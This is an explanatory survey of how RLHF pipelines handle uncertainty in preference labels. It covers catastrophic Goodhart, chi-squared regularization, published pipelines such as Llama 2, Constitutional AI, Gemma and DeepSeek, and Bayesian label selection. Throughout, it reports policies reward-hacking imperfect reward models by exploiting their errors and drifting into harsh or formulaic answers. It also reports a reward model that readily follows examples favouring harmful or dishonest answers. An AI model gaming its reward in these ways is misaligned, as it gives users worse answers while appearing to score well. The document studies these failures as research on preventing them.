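A heavy-tailed error might exceed t with probability 1/t³, and a light-tailed error with probability e^(−t). In either case, if a policy gives responses with errors above t in a fraction 10/t of cases and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its average reward rises by at least about 10 points.

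| Size of the error, t | How often the policy gives such a response | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

If the reward error has a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with less KL divergence by relying on rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case some policies have arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the reference model, yet are no better than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

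The Bayesian formula also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference model, is then infinite at every β, so no posterior exists. A real model has a maximum response length and therefore finitely many responses, so its Z is finite, but this gives little protection if some of those responses have enormous rewards.

The result is much better when the error has light tails. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. When the error and the true value are both normal with equal variance, half of every gain in reward is a gain in true value, as in the earlier example with 16 responses.

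Gao and colleagues derive a similar split and conclude that independent noise of this kind makes the gold score grow more slowly than the learned score but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation, as in the earlier example of summaries that grow too long.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues warn that natural ways of weakening it don't work. In a case adapted from theirs, true value follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Scores are exact except for responses with a value between −1 and 1, whose scores have a normal error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the highest scores belong to this middle group, so the average value of responses scoring above a threshold levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

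Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, but its divergence would be about 13 nats because the sequence was so improbable.

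Catastrophic Goodhart therefore looks unlikely with these two models. But the measurements cover the reward, not its error, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. A bounded reward would rule out the problem, but it has drawbacks in some settings. For example, a stock-trading agent whose profits are clipped has no incentive to avoid huge losses. Since these reward models seem to have light tails and policies overoptimize anyway, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works.

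### A distance that tracks the labels

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that a measure of distance other than KL divergence would better reflect reward uncertainty. They assume that raters compared responses drawn from the reference model, so the labels provide the least evidence about responses that model rarely gives.

In this example, a policy gives some type of response half of the time. The table shows what happens as that type becomes rarer in the reference model.

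| Share under the reference model | Expected number in 10,000 draws | KL divergence | Possible growth in reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.6 | 5 times |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3.9 | 50 times |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 6.2 | 500 times |

The last column is √C, where C is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the new policy's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that a reward model's average error on these responses is at most roughly √C times its typical error on the reference model's responses. Each row has a hundredth as many examples as the one above, which makes an estimate from them about ten times less precise. From one row to the next, √C grows by a factor of ten, while the KL divergence rises by only 2.3.

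C equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance based on the squared difference between the probability ratio π/π_ref and 1. Penalizing this divergence therefore acts somewhat like an uncertainty penalty, without requiring an ensemble. Huang and colleagues add the penalty to DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) in the training loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They also limit how large the implied reward differences can become.

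Under a KL penalty, π* can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. With the extra term, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the three-response example, the new penalty at β = 0.25 gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.38 and 0.49, while the KL penalty gives the third response a probability of 0.96.

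An example from Huang and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows why this matters when the reward model is wrong. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each appear 0.05% of the time. All other responses are worth 0. There is a 14% chance that 1,000 comparisons include neither rare response, in which case the reward model's ranking of the two is a guess.

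If the reward model wrongly scores the worthless rare response highly, a KL-regularized policy at β = 0.05 gives that response 96% of the time. With the chi-squared term, the policy gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe response about 99%. A larger β helps the KL policy, but even at the best β its average true reward is 0.03 lower than that of always giving the safe response. The chi-squared policy's smallest shortfall is about 0.003. Both policies use the same wrong reward, so the difference comes entirely from how they treat a response the labels never covered.

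Huang and colleagues then compared their method, χPO, with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

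The difference between the two methods' best results is well within the measurement error. χPO is more tolerant of a badly chosen β and long training, but part of this advantage comes from using the same β for both methods, which gives χPO a stronger penalty. After four passes at β = 0.05, χPO had also declined.

The guarantee also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can form cycles, no method can guarantee a good policy just because the labels cover that policy's responses. The penalty measures only how much data there is, so it does not protect against errors that raters share.

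### Close to the reference model or close to the labels

Reward models often learn from responses that other language models wrote, so the labeled responses can differ from those the reference model is likely to produce. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty keeps the policy out of well-labeled regions far from the reference model and lets it into unlabeled regions nearby.

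Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token of the responses in the preference data. A token is "supported" if its probability in that data, given the text so far, is above zero. During reinforcement learning, unsupported tokens get the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their ordinary value. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice the method needs a cutoff above zero.

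Dai and colleagues first checked whether support predicts accuracy. They collected responses from training runs and paired each with one from the starting model. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where chance is 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. That makes the comparison harder to interpret, because optimization has also selected later responses for high scores, and the reward model tends to overrate such responses whether or not they are supported.

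In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With the new method, the gold score kept rising for all three reward model sizes. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models that used either the minimum score or a variance penalty. With the KL penalty, across several coefficients, the gold score started to fall at distances from the reference model where the new method was still improving. This is fairly direct evidence that distance from the reference model is the wrong thing to limit, at least when a gold model defines quality.

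However, support is a crude measure of evidence. A token that occurs once in the preference data can count as much as one that occurs a thousand times, and the method never uses the labels. Dai and colleagues assume that the reward model is accurate where it has data, and they note that a new kind of prompt may have no supported responses.

### Matching the penalty to the number of labels

The formula for π* does not include the number of labels, but in two of these analyses that number affects how strong the update should be. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a safe general choice is a β proportional to one over the square root of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels would justify a β about a third as large. The update therefore becomes stronger as evidence accumulates, as it would in ordinary inference.

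Aouad and colleagues similarly recommend letting the KL divergence itself grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a slower increase wastes information and a faster one risks overoptimization. On the simplest reading, ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The square-root pattern from their best-of-n experiments also held when they reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt with e^(r/β), which approximates π* without any training.

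Neither rule gives developers a number they can simply use. The right constant in Huang and colleagues' rule depends on the range of the rewards and the variety of possible policies. In Aouad and colleagues' rule, it depends on how much labels for one prompt reveal about others, which the rule represents by a single parameter that no one can observe directly. Both rules also treat labels that share an error as independent.

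## How do published training pipelines handle doubt about their labels?

Developers have mostly handled doubt about preference labels by adjusting the labels or collecting new ones rather than keeping a probability distribution over what people want. The original RLHF system used uncertainty more explicitly than the language-model pipelines that followed it. More recent pipelines take part of their reward from programs that check answers or from other language models, so the doubt is increasingly about those programs and models instead of human raters.

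### Three predictors and a 10% error rate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip that showed better behavior. With about 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

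The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model with one change. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the probability of choosing the first clip

0.05 + 0.9 × σ(reward gap)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The paper's stated reason is that people make mistakes at a steady rate, however obvious the right answer is, whereas in the plain Bradley-Terry model the chance of an error falls toward zero as the difference in reward between the two options grows.

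The change limits how much any one label can count. Suppose the first clip is 6 points ahead under one hypothesis and 6 points behind under another. A single label multiplies the odds between them by about 400 under the plain model, but by only 18 with the 10% error rate. During training, a label that contradicts a 6-point lead produces a gradient against that lead of almost 1 in the plain model, but only 0.04 with the error rate, so one mistaken label can't undo the effect of many others. The correction covers only random mistakes, not errors that many raters share.

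Raters could also decline to choose. If they marked two clips as equally good, the system recorded half a vote for each. If they couldn't compare the clips, it discarded the pair. Half a vote for each clip is evidence that their rewards are equal and pulls the gap between those rewards toward zero, whereas a rater who can't compare the clips provides no such evidence.

To estimate uncertainty, the system trained three reward predictors, each on a random resample of the comparisons. The policy learned from their average, so disagreement among them didn't lower any reward. The system used disagreement only to choose which pairs of clips to send to raters. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and sent those on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer.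 On some tasks the rule did worse than random selection, and Gleave and Irving later found no benefit from a similar rule on summaries.

Collecting labels throughout training mattered a great deal. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policy then reached situations those clips didn't cover.

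### Calibrated scores and a second reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic's language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and compared two responses at each turn. The policy learned from a single reward model that used the plain Bradley-Terry formula.

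Bai and colleagues checked whether score differences predicted how often crowdworkers preferred one response to another. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. But calibration got worse at high scores, and reinforcement learning trains models to produce high-scoring responses. The researchers attributed the worse calibration to a lack of labels on very good responses.

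"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) tests for overoptimization by splitting the comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. The paper trains a policy against the first reward model and scores its responses with the second. The two models' scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, and the divergence began sooner with smaller reward models. This test detects errors that come from one half of the data, but the paper acknowledges that both reward models can still make the same mistake.

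They found some confident mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the worst one, the reward model scored a polished but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing. The preference for polish could have come from the raters, but unfamiliar text may also explain the error, because people wrote both replies and the reward model was trained only on model-written ones.

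The researchers' main remedy was to collect new labels. About once a week, they put their latest policies in front of crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained. To separate the effect of newer labels from that of more labels, they tested two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from early models, and the other was split equally among early models, models that used best-of-n sampling and recently trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed dataset. The benefit therefore came from labeling the kinds of responses that optimization produces, for which a reward model has the least evidence.

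The pipeline relied much less on the KL penalty. The penalty's weight was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so it usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference between two responses raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 50% to only 52.5%. Bai and colleagues remarked that the penalty might be entirely unnecessary. They also suggested that punishing bad behavior more strongly could improve the worst responses, but they kept the ordinary score as the reward.

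### Soft labels from a model judge

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness and used a language model to label harmlessness. The dataset contained 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 from the model, so the model supplied 57% of the labels. For each of its labels, the model read a conversation, two responses and a written principle for choosing between them, then answered A or B.

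The researchers recorded the probabilities that the model gave to A and B instead of only its choice. If q is the probability for A, the usual loss becomes

−q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap)

where the gap is A's reward minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals q, so a soft label of 0.8 leads to a gap of 1.39. A hard label of 1 would push the gap up without limit. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

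That changed when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The reasoning usually ended by endorsing one option, after which the model gave that option a probability close to 1. This number reflects how clearly the reasoning reached a conclusion, not how likely the conclusion is to be right. Another attempt at the same question might have ended with the other option. Instead of sampling several attempts for each label, the researchers limited the probabilities to a fixed range:

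| Allowed range | Largest gap that a label supports | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, with a probability of 0.99 | 4.60 | More extreme responses |
| 20% to 80% | 1.39 | Slight improvement |
| 40% to 60% | 0.41 | Further improvement |

The main results use the 40% to 60% range. Since the original probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, almost every label became 0.4 or 0.6. A dangerous response and a slightly tactless one could then lose by the same amount. The limit therefore restrains the reward rather than estimating how often the judge is right.

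The researchers also varied the judge's instructions by drawing one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which they found made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. The reward model didn't receive the principle as an input, so the principle was hidden context in the sense of Siththaranjan and colleagues. If two principles favored different responses, the reward model averaged those preferences into a single score. Averaging reduces the influence of an oddly worded principle but doesn't remove a bias that the judge has under all 16. With too much training, policies still became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

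### Margins for strong preferences

Meta's pipeline for its chat models, described in *Llama 2* (2023), collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Raters also stated how much better the chosen response was, on a four-point scale. The developers turned this rating into a margin m in the loss:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart. It improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

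The margin also changes what the scores mean. Suppose three raters pick A, one picks B, and every label has a margin of 1. The plain loss gives a score gap of 1.10, which reproduces the 75% share. The loss with margins gives 1.78, which would predict 86%. With a positive margin, the formula's values for "A wins" and "B wins" add up to less than 1, so they aren't probabilities of the two possible labels. A likelihood for this kind of data would assign a probability to each of the four possible ratings, whereas the margin uses the strength of a preference to set how far apart the scores should be.

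The stated strength does contain useful evidence about noise, as the accuracy of the final reward models shows:

| Rater's statement | Helpfulness model on helpfulness labels | Safety model on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Labels in the last row are close to unpredictable. That category includes both responses of equal quality and cases where the rater can't tell which response is better, which Christiano and colleagues had kept separate.

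Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. The models score different qualities, so they don't form an ensemble that measures uncertainty. Meta used the safety score as the reward when a prompt was likely to provoke an unsafe answer or the safety score fell below 0.15, and used the helpfulness score otherwise. Comparisons alone can't establish an absolute threshold, but raters had also marked whether responses were safe, so Meta could test this one. On the test data, 89% of the responses scoring below the threshold were unsafe, and these made up 55% of all unsafe responses.

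The developers rescaled the rewards to a standard mean and spread before subtracting the KL penalty. This made training more stable, but it also enlarged the small reward gaps that noisy labels produce. Without the rescaling, those small gaps would keep the policy closer to the reference model.

Meta set the weight of the KL penalty at 0.01 for its models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. *Llama 2* justifies the penalty as a way to stabilize training and reduce reward hacking. Meta applied it only in the last of five rounds of training, because in the earlier rounds it fine-tuned the model on the winning responses from a form of best-of-n sampling. Like Anthropic, Meta collected new comparisons every week using its latest model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar kinds of responses.

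### Averaged reward models in Gemma

Google's first open Gemma models used a Bradley-Terry reward function trained on human preference pairs. According to *Gemma* (2024), the developers also used a more capable language model to compare the policy's responses with those of baseline models, and used the results to choose training settings and to limit reward hacking. Like Anthropic's second reward model, this was a check separate from the reward used to train the policy.

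Developers had little reason to replace the Bradley-Terry loss if they judged reward models by accuracy. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared it with several alternatives on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and found that Bradley-Terry gave the best balance across the four. Such a comparison measures how often models rank responses correctly, so it wouldn't reveal any advantage from knowing which rankings are doubtful.

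The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is one of the few reports on a released model family that name a method using several reward models. Gemma 3 learned partly from weight-averaged reward models (WARM) trained on human feedback, which gave it some protection from noisy labels but no estimate of uncertainty. It also received rewards from running code and from math problems with known answers. The report's account of this training doesn't give the reward models' loss, the number of models averaged or the weight of any KL penalty.

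Gemma 4's post-training is less well documented than Gemma 3's. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Its account of instruction tuning doesn't mention reward models, a KL penalty or the collection of preference labels. Gemma 4 may well use averaged reward models too, but the description is too general to confirm it.

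Some developers now use a reward model trained by others. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, takes its reward from a public Skywork model with 8 billion parameters and collects no new human labels. It uses prompts from HH-RLHF but uses that dataset's preference labels only to analyze the data. Using a public reward model makes the work easy to reproduce, but it means the policy's developers start from the model's scores instead of labels. During training, they tracked reward-model scores on a separate set of prompts. Those scores can show whether the policy's gains extend to new prompts, but without new labels they can't show whether people would agree with the reward model.

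### Rewards from rules and from models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded to doubt about learned rewards by not using them to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025). The model instead learned from rules that checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, quotes the developers' explanation that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. DeepSeek had also tried reward models that score each step of a solution, but gave them up partly because it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right and because the reward models would have needed repeated retraining.

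Scoring answers with rules removes the doubt about raters, but the rules can still fail to match what people want. The training program in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) looks for the final answer near the end of a response and compares it with the answer key character by character. Training treats this rule as the definition of a correct answer, so "12.0" gets no reward when the key is "12", even though a mathematician would accept both.

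Developers increasingly use language models to judge responses to the many requests that have no answer key. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) combines checkable rewards with a "self-critique" reward, in which the model evaluates its own outputs against a rubric, or list of criteria. A model may overlook the same kinds of error when judging as when writing, so this reward is vulnerable to the shared mistakes that ensembles fail to detect.

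DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for tasks that rules can't check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a set of reward models that score each response. Training subtracts the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. The reward models may cover different tasks, so having several doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek measured their disagreement.

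*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents the next generation of models. According to the technical blog post *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), the developers first trained specialist models in areas such as math, code and agent tasks. Where answers were hard to verify, they used a generative reward model. This is a language model that writes an evaluation instead of only producing a number. Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, reports that this reduced the need for large-scale human annotation but still required evaluation data guided by rubrics. People therefore still influence the reward, though more through the criteria than through individual choices.

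When a model replaces human raters, the likelihood has to describe different errors. Human slips are partly independent, so a second rater adds evidence. A second verdict from the same model shows whether it is consistent, but a bias in the model can affect both verdicts. A model that reasons before it judges may also become too certain, as Anthropic's did. Its written reasons can help a developer find a mistake, but they don't provide a probability that the verdict is right.

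### Training without a KL penalty

Two recent research projects trained without the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with software tools, includes the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero. *Learned Reporting Preferences* also disables it. Both list this as a training setting without justifying it, and neither is a developer's pipeline for a released assistant.

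One plausible reason is that the rewards are checkable. An answer key is as accurate for an unusual solution as for a familiar one, so staying close to the reference model has less benefit and may keep the policy from finding better methods. The argument is weaker when a checker accepts tricks, because training may then produce a better or worse mix of responses than the reference model's, as in *Wrong the Same Way*.

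DeepSeek kept the KL penalty as an option, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths. The strength for each domain could in principle reflect how much evidence supports the reward there, as Huang and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. But DeepSeek describes the variation as a finding from practice, not as a rule based on the number of labels.

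The same pipeline also uses KL divergence to measure how far the current policy has moved from the version that generated a response. If it has moved too far and the response's reward is below average, the pipeline ignores that response. This keeps training stable when responses are slightly out of date, but it doesn't replace the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

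### The pipelines against the five requirements

The table compares six pipelines against the five requirements for treating labels as evidence. "Not used" means the developers describe a design without the feature. "Not disclosed" means they don't state in their account of post-training whether they used it.

| Pipeline | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior | Decisions | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
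| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | Penalty on large weights | Rough: three predictors | Average reward only | Throughout training, with questions chosen by disagreement |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Bradley-Terry | Pre-trained starting weights | Not used | One score, very weak KL penalty | About weekly, on recent policies |
| *Constitutional AI*, 2022 | Bradley-Terry with soft labels | Pre-trained starting weights | Not used | One score, same training settings as Bai and colleagues | Not used |
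| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Bradley-Terry loss with margins | Chat model's starting weights | Not used | Safety score takes priority, KL penalty | Weekly, on the latest model |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Averaged into one network | KL penalty not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

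The entries under "Prior" fit the term only loosely. Starting weights and a penalty on large weights both influence which reward function training finds, but none of these developers chose them to express a belief about what people want.

The older language-model pipelines most clearly resemble reasoning from evidence in their collection of fresh labels. Anthropic and Meta both collected new labels because their policies had changed, but neither describes choosing individual comparisons by how much a reward model would learn from them. At Anthropic, the crowdworkers' own conversations largely determined which comparisons it collected.

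The gaps in the last two rows don't show that Google abandoned these methods. The lack of detail isn't unique to Google, either. NVIDIA hosts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its information page lists the model's training stages but marks the collection and labeling of its training data as "Undisclosed". An outsider can't tell from this whether the developer measured disagreement among raters or reward models, or whether anyone collected new labels after the policy changed.

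## What would a full posterior over preferences add?

Most of these pipelines reduce the evidence from preference labels to one score per response. A score is enough to rank responses, but not to decide when to ask the user a question, which label to collect next, or how far to change a belief in light of new evidence after training. A posterior supports all three decisions. Researchers have built parts of a system that would use a posterior this way, mostly with small models and simulated raters.

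### When asking beats guessing

Suppose an answer scores 1 if it fits what the user wants and 0 if it doesn't, and asking the user first subtracts 0.1. An assistant that is 75% confident in its guess can expect 0.75 from guessing, or 0.9 from asking if the reply makes clear what the user wants. At 90% confidence the two options are equal, and at 95% guessing yields 0.95 while asking still yields 0.9, so the assistant should guess.

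Asking can help even if the user's reply might be wrong. If replies are right 90% of the time, an assistant that starts at 75% confidence will choose correctly 90% of the time after asking, so asking has an expected value of 0.8, which is higher than guessing. If it starts at 90% confidence, a contrary reply would only lower its confidence to 50%, so asking couldn't improve its choice.

An assistant needs more than an answer's mean reward to decide whether to ask the user a clarifying question. Suppose asking reduces the reward by 0.1 and an answer has a mean reward of 0.75. The answer may have a 75% chance of being exactly right and a 25% chance of being useless, with another answer being right in the remaining cases. Asking then raises the expected reward to 0.9. But if every user would find the answer worth 0.75 because it is decent and nothing better is available, asking lowers the reward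 to 0.65.

Standard RLHF adds another obstacle because it scores each response on its own. A clarifying question contains no answer, so it earns 0 on this scale, or −0.1 after subtracting for the user's trouble. Guessing earns 0.75, so the policy will guess. The 0.9 for asking comes from the better answer that follows, which isn't counted in the question's score. Averaging each response's reward over a full posterior doesn't help, because it still gives each response a single number.

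Training therefore encourages the policy to ask only if asking earns reward. Raters could give good questions high scores, or training could reward the outcome of a whole conversation, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their games with hidden goals. A fixed reward for every question would work less well, because at 0.9, for example, the policy would ask in both of the cases above, including the one where no reply could improve the answer.

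### Lavaland

Alice's robot, which meets lava that its reward function never mentions, comes from an experiment on acting under a posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces good behavior in the training environment. In their likelihood, the probability of the written reward is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward of the behavior it produces in training)

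where β here expresses how reliable the designer is. Training without lava therefore leaves the designer's view of lava open.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested planning with a posterior over reward functions in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no feature that marked lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. Robots that sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the cells into the known terrain types, because it could mistake lava for the target terrain.

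Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. Suppose one sampled reward function scores action A ten points above action B, and another scores it one point below. If B is set to zero under both functions, the worst case for A is −1, so the planner picks B. If A is set to zero instead, the worst case for B is −10, so the planner picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average features of behavior in the training environment, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

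Another drawback of caution is that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the posterior to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Choosing which pair to label

If raters can label only some comparisons, a posterior can help choose which ones. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each prompt and tested four ways of choosing which two to label. Passive selection took two at random. Boltzmann selection favored responses with high predicted rewards, without estimating uncertainty. The other two methods used an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's frozen features. Infomax chose the pair on which the ensemble disagreed most about which response would win, and double Thompson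 sampling chose two responses that each had some chance of being the best.

Double Thompson sampling draws a random ensemble member and takes the response that member scores highest, then repeats the draw until it gets a different response. Suppose six of the ten members rank response A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first. Raters then see A against B about 71% of the time, A against C about 22% and B against C about 8%. A response D that no member ranks first almost never appears, even if the members disagree widely about how bad it is, whereas Infomax might collect many labels on D.

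Double Thompson sampling matched the quality that passive selection reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. It also did much better than Boltzmann selection, which uses only the scores, so the uncertainty estimates helped. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to its selecting for information that doesn't help to find good responses.

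Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from choosing summary comparisons by ensemble disagreement. A difference in what the two studies measured may explain part of the contrast. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy across ordinary comparisons, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, which depends mainly on accuracy among the best responses. The raters also differed, since Gleave and Irving used labels from people and Dwaracherla and colleagues simulated raters with a larger reward model that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

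Two years later, some of the same researchers let the policy learn during the experiment. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 simulated labels, updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. They chose two of 16 responses to each prompt by applying the same disagreement rule as infomax to an ensemble of 100 small networks. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

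With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Unlike standard RLHF, it collected labels on the current policy's responses and chose pairs by uncertainty. A version that collected labels the same way but chose pairs at random also did much better than standard RLHF, so the posterior accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive amount to every training signal because earlier methods of this kind collapsed after a while.

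The projected gain at 1 million labels is 1,000-fold. This figure comes from extending fitted curves until standard RLHF has 1 billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. The tenfold gain was measured, but with a simulated rater that also judged the results.

### What a 14% improvement measures

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* reports a 14% improvement over standard RLHF from choosing which comparisons to label with a Laplace posterior over the reward model's last layer. The improvement is in the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, not in the quality of a trained policy. Accuracy rose 8.6 percentage points, from 54.9% to 63.5%. That is a 16% improvement over the baseline, though dividing the gain by the new accuracy gives 14%.

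The result comes from a single run with 3,500 labels, a 70-million-parameter language model and another reward model in place of human raters. The baseline did slightly worse in this run than the 56.1% it averaged over three runs with only 1,400 labels, which suggests that chance had a considerable effect. The best method's advantage in the three-run experiment was 3.6 points.

The best setting in the larger experiment also made limited use of uncertainty. It chose the first response by sampling from the posterior and the rival mainly by its predicted score. Choosing the rival purely by uncertainty gave 58.7%, a gain of 3.8 points. The paper attributes this to exploration helping less once the reward model is accurate enough, but an accuracy near 60% is not far above chance.

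### Revising beliefs after training

An ordinary reward model stops learning when training ends. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train one that takes example preferences as input, along with the two responses to compare. It outputs a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, for the chance that the first response is preferred. The distribution has a mean and a concentration, which works like a count of labels. With a mean of 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.19 at a concentration of 4 and 0.04 at a concentration of 100. These correspond to 3 of 4 labels and 75 of 100 labels favoring the first response, which a Bradley-Terry score doesn't distinguish.

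On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A fixed Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2%, almost as high. The examples were useful mainly because they could change the model's standard of judgment without retraining. When Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples, the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference rose at roughly the same rate. With 64 examples, the two shares differed by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

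The model will also follow examples that favor harmful or dishonest answers, with up to 89% accuracy. Updating on evidence does not prevent this, because the model treats examples from any source as showing the right standard.

The concentration is less informative than it looks. Hong and colleagues start from a uniform prior and reduce its influence as the number of examples N grows. They prove that the training loss is lowest when the concentration equals 2 + N/λ, where λ is a setting. With λ at 0.1 and eight examples, the concentration is 82, which would normally take 80 direct labels of the pair in question. The formula depends on the number of examples but not on how well they agree or how relevant they are. The pull toward the prior still helped a great deal. With 32 examples, the average gap in the reversal test on a safety dataset was 0.10 with it and 0.25 without it.

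### A posterior that narrows in rounds

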